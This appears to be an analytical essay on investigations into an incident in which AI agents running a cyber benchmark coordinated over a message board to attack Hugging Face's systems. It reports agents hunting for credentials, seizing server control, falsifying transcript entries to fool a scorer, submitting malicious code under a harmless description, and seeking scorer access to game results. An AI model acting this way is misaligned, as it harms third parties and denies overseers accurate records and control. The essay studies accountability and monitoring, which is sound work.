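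Wijk and colleagues counted the attackers by having GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and look for agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something "clearly instrumental to the attack", which included searching for Hugging Face credentials. About 700 agents met this definition. They report no error rate for the classification. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how many agents took part, but it doesn't measure how much each one did, because an agent that broke into a server counts the same as one that briefly looked for a password.

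The investigators checked more carefully whether they had the right transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more, leaving one with no identifiable author. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though a sample of 100 is also consistent with a figure just below 95%. Because many transcripts have gaps or end early, the dataset records only a little over 90% of that activity.

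This is a rare measurement of trace completeness for a real failure, and it was possible only because the message board served as a second record. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators and OpenAI traced messages back to that set, they found that it contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set. The board wasn't a complete record either, because agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages on that server, but the investigators didn't check this figure carefully.

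Agents signed their messages with made-up names, and the investigators thought until their third visit that one of these, PHASEONE, was a stage of a project. The agents sometimes confused one another as well. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had added these signatures to 429 messages, well under 1% of the total.

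### Which agent to blame

Several agents could arguably be called the cause of the attack. One started the main board and was the first to ask there for Hugging Face credentials. A second found working credentials and made the first breakthrough at Hugging Face. A third gained deeper access and became an important coordinator. But OpenAI's report attributes the main confirmed chain of intrusion to a single instance of the internal model. The two reports may define that chain differently, but readers can't match OpenAI's unnamed instance with any agent that Wijk and colleagues describe.

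A rule that assigns blame to the earliest decisive error might select the agent that started the board. But other agents had set up a less popular board about five hours earlier, so the attack might have happened without that agent. If so, the agent's leave-one-out effect would be zero, as it is for each coder in the double bug.

The agent that succeeded the founder organised much of the work on the board. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, so an agent's influence over the group is a poor guide to its responsibility for the attack.

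Counterfactual replay, which involves removing one agent and running the rest many times, could help settle the question. The investigators couldn't try this because OpenAI had encrypted the internal model and withdrawn it from research use. A proper test would also need a safe copy of Hugging Face's systems as they were that week.

### Transcripts that record things that didn't happen

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that agents deliberately falsified. Wijk and colleagues describe all the cases they found as small tests that were easy to recognise. But their search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the true share is probably higher.

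The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they rarely wrote about deceiving people. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the transcript check they expected.

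The two reports seem to disagree about the effect of the falsification. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

False entries are a problem for any metric that assumes the trace is accurate. A completeness score would count a false entry as a recorded event. A tamper-evident log would preserve the entry, since it was already false when first recorded. A judge model looking for the decisive error would treat it as accurate, and so would the annotators whose labels are used to score the judge.

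Replay methods differ in how they would handle a false result from the original run. In a predictable environment, ReplayRCA's check against the original results could expose it, whereas SymTrace would feed it back to the agents.

The 7% is the share of transcripts that contain false entries. The share of entries that are false must be far smaller, since many transcripts run to millions of tokens. But an account of what a group did depends on many transcripts. If false entries were spread evenly among the agents, an investigator who relied on ten transcripts would have about a 52% chance of including at least one affected transcript (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

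Researchers could measure this kind of accuracy by comparing a random sample of entries with records that the agents can't alter. The investigators did a similar check on their estimates of when individual actions happened. The transcripts didn't show these times, so the investigators had estimated them from clues such as dates in the agents' output. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. In a larger test against known times within the transcripts, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, which is large enough to change which agent seems to have acted first.

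The board's integrity is also uncertain. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the solutions, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal them.

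The investigators' numbers come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and labelled each agent's reasons, often more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
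| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose each agent's primary reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators say these two reasons were often hard to separate, and they had no time to check the labels in detail.

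Better evidence for their conclusion is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Stealing more flags would therefore have gained them little, whereas information about the scorer might have shown them how to get a flag accepted. In fact, the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had.

The agents seem to have started looking for a way to cheat because some tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Only 22% of the tasks are unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or some of the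 recorded solutions relied on another method.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

These findings depend on what the agents wrote, and nobody could run a faithfulness test on a model that OpenAI had made inaccessible. They also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used for most of their analysis even though instances of it made up about 5% of the attackers. It produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of this without checking it.

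The investigators warn that the model they used for analysis made errors that they took time to notice. It left out a large amount of data when drawing one chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

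They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but six days was far too short to read the transcripts by hand. A model from another company could have repeated part of the analysis. Planting known examples of misconduct in some transcripts would also have shown how many the model missed.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The chronology in OpenAI's report makes the incident look less surprising than the report suggests. The report describes it as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

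| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required |
| 4–5 July | A server failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
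| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It adds that leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's existence or importance in early July, although responders had identified a board on 27 June. The information evidently did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

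The report also traces the behaviour to training, in which models sometimes received rewards after getting round the limits of a task. This kind of probing became more common in one training run that contributed to the internal model, and serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply in such a run. OpenAI also ran the evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its production instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

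OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built that system knowing what had happened, so even if it would have caught this incident, that is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

The report traces responsibility only as far as the company. It doesn't identify who approved the restart on 7 July or who had the authority to refuse it. One planned change is to clarify who can decide to pause an activity, which suggests this was unclear before. The on-call staff are the only people whose advice the report describes, and they could become a moral crumple zone if readers blamed them for a decision that others should have been in a position to make. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds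 to such incidents.

### The terms of the outside investigation

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they spent six because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They had one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

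OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

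Critics objected that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the questions and controlled what the investigators could publish, and it can decide whether to invite them again. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the last point, writing that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls. But they stand by their conclusions and argue that bringing in outside researchers early sets a good precedent.

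The arrangement limited which questions the investigators could ask more than it limited what they could report. The report still includes awkward findings, such as the false transcripts and the shortcomings of OpenAI's model as an analyst. In Bovens's terms, the investigators were a weak forum. They could question OpenAI about its agents' behaviour and judge the answers, but they couldn't compel answers, examine OpenAI's decisions or impose any consequence beyond publishing what it allowed.

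METR had already published a proposal for investigating how agents behaved in an incident of this kind. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in that proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark contributed. The investigation left out three other topics from METR's proposal:

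- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how developers could correct it

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI's report covers all three, along with the role of training, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.
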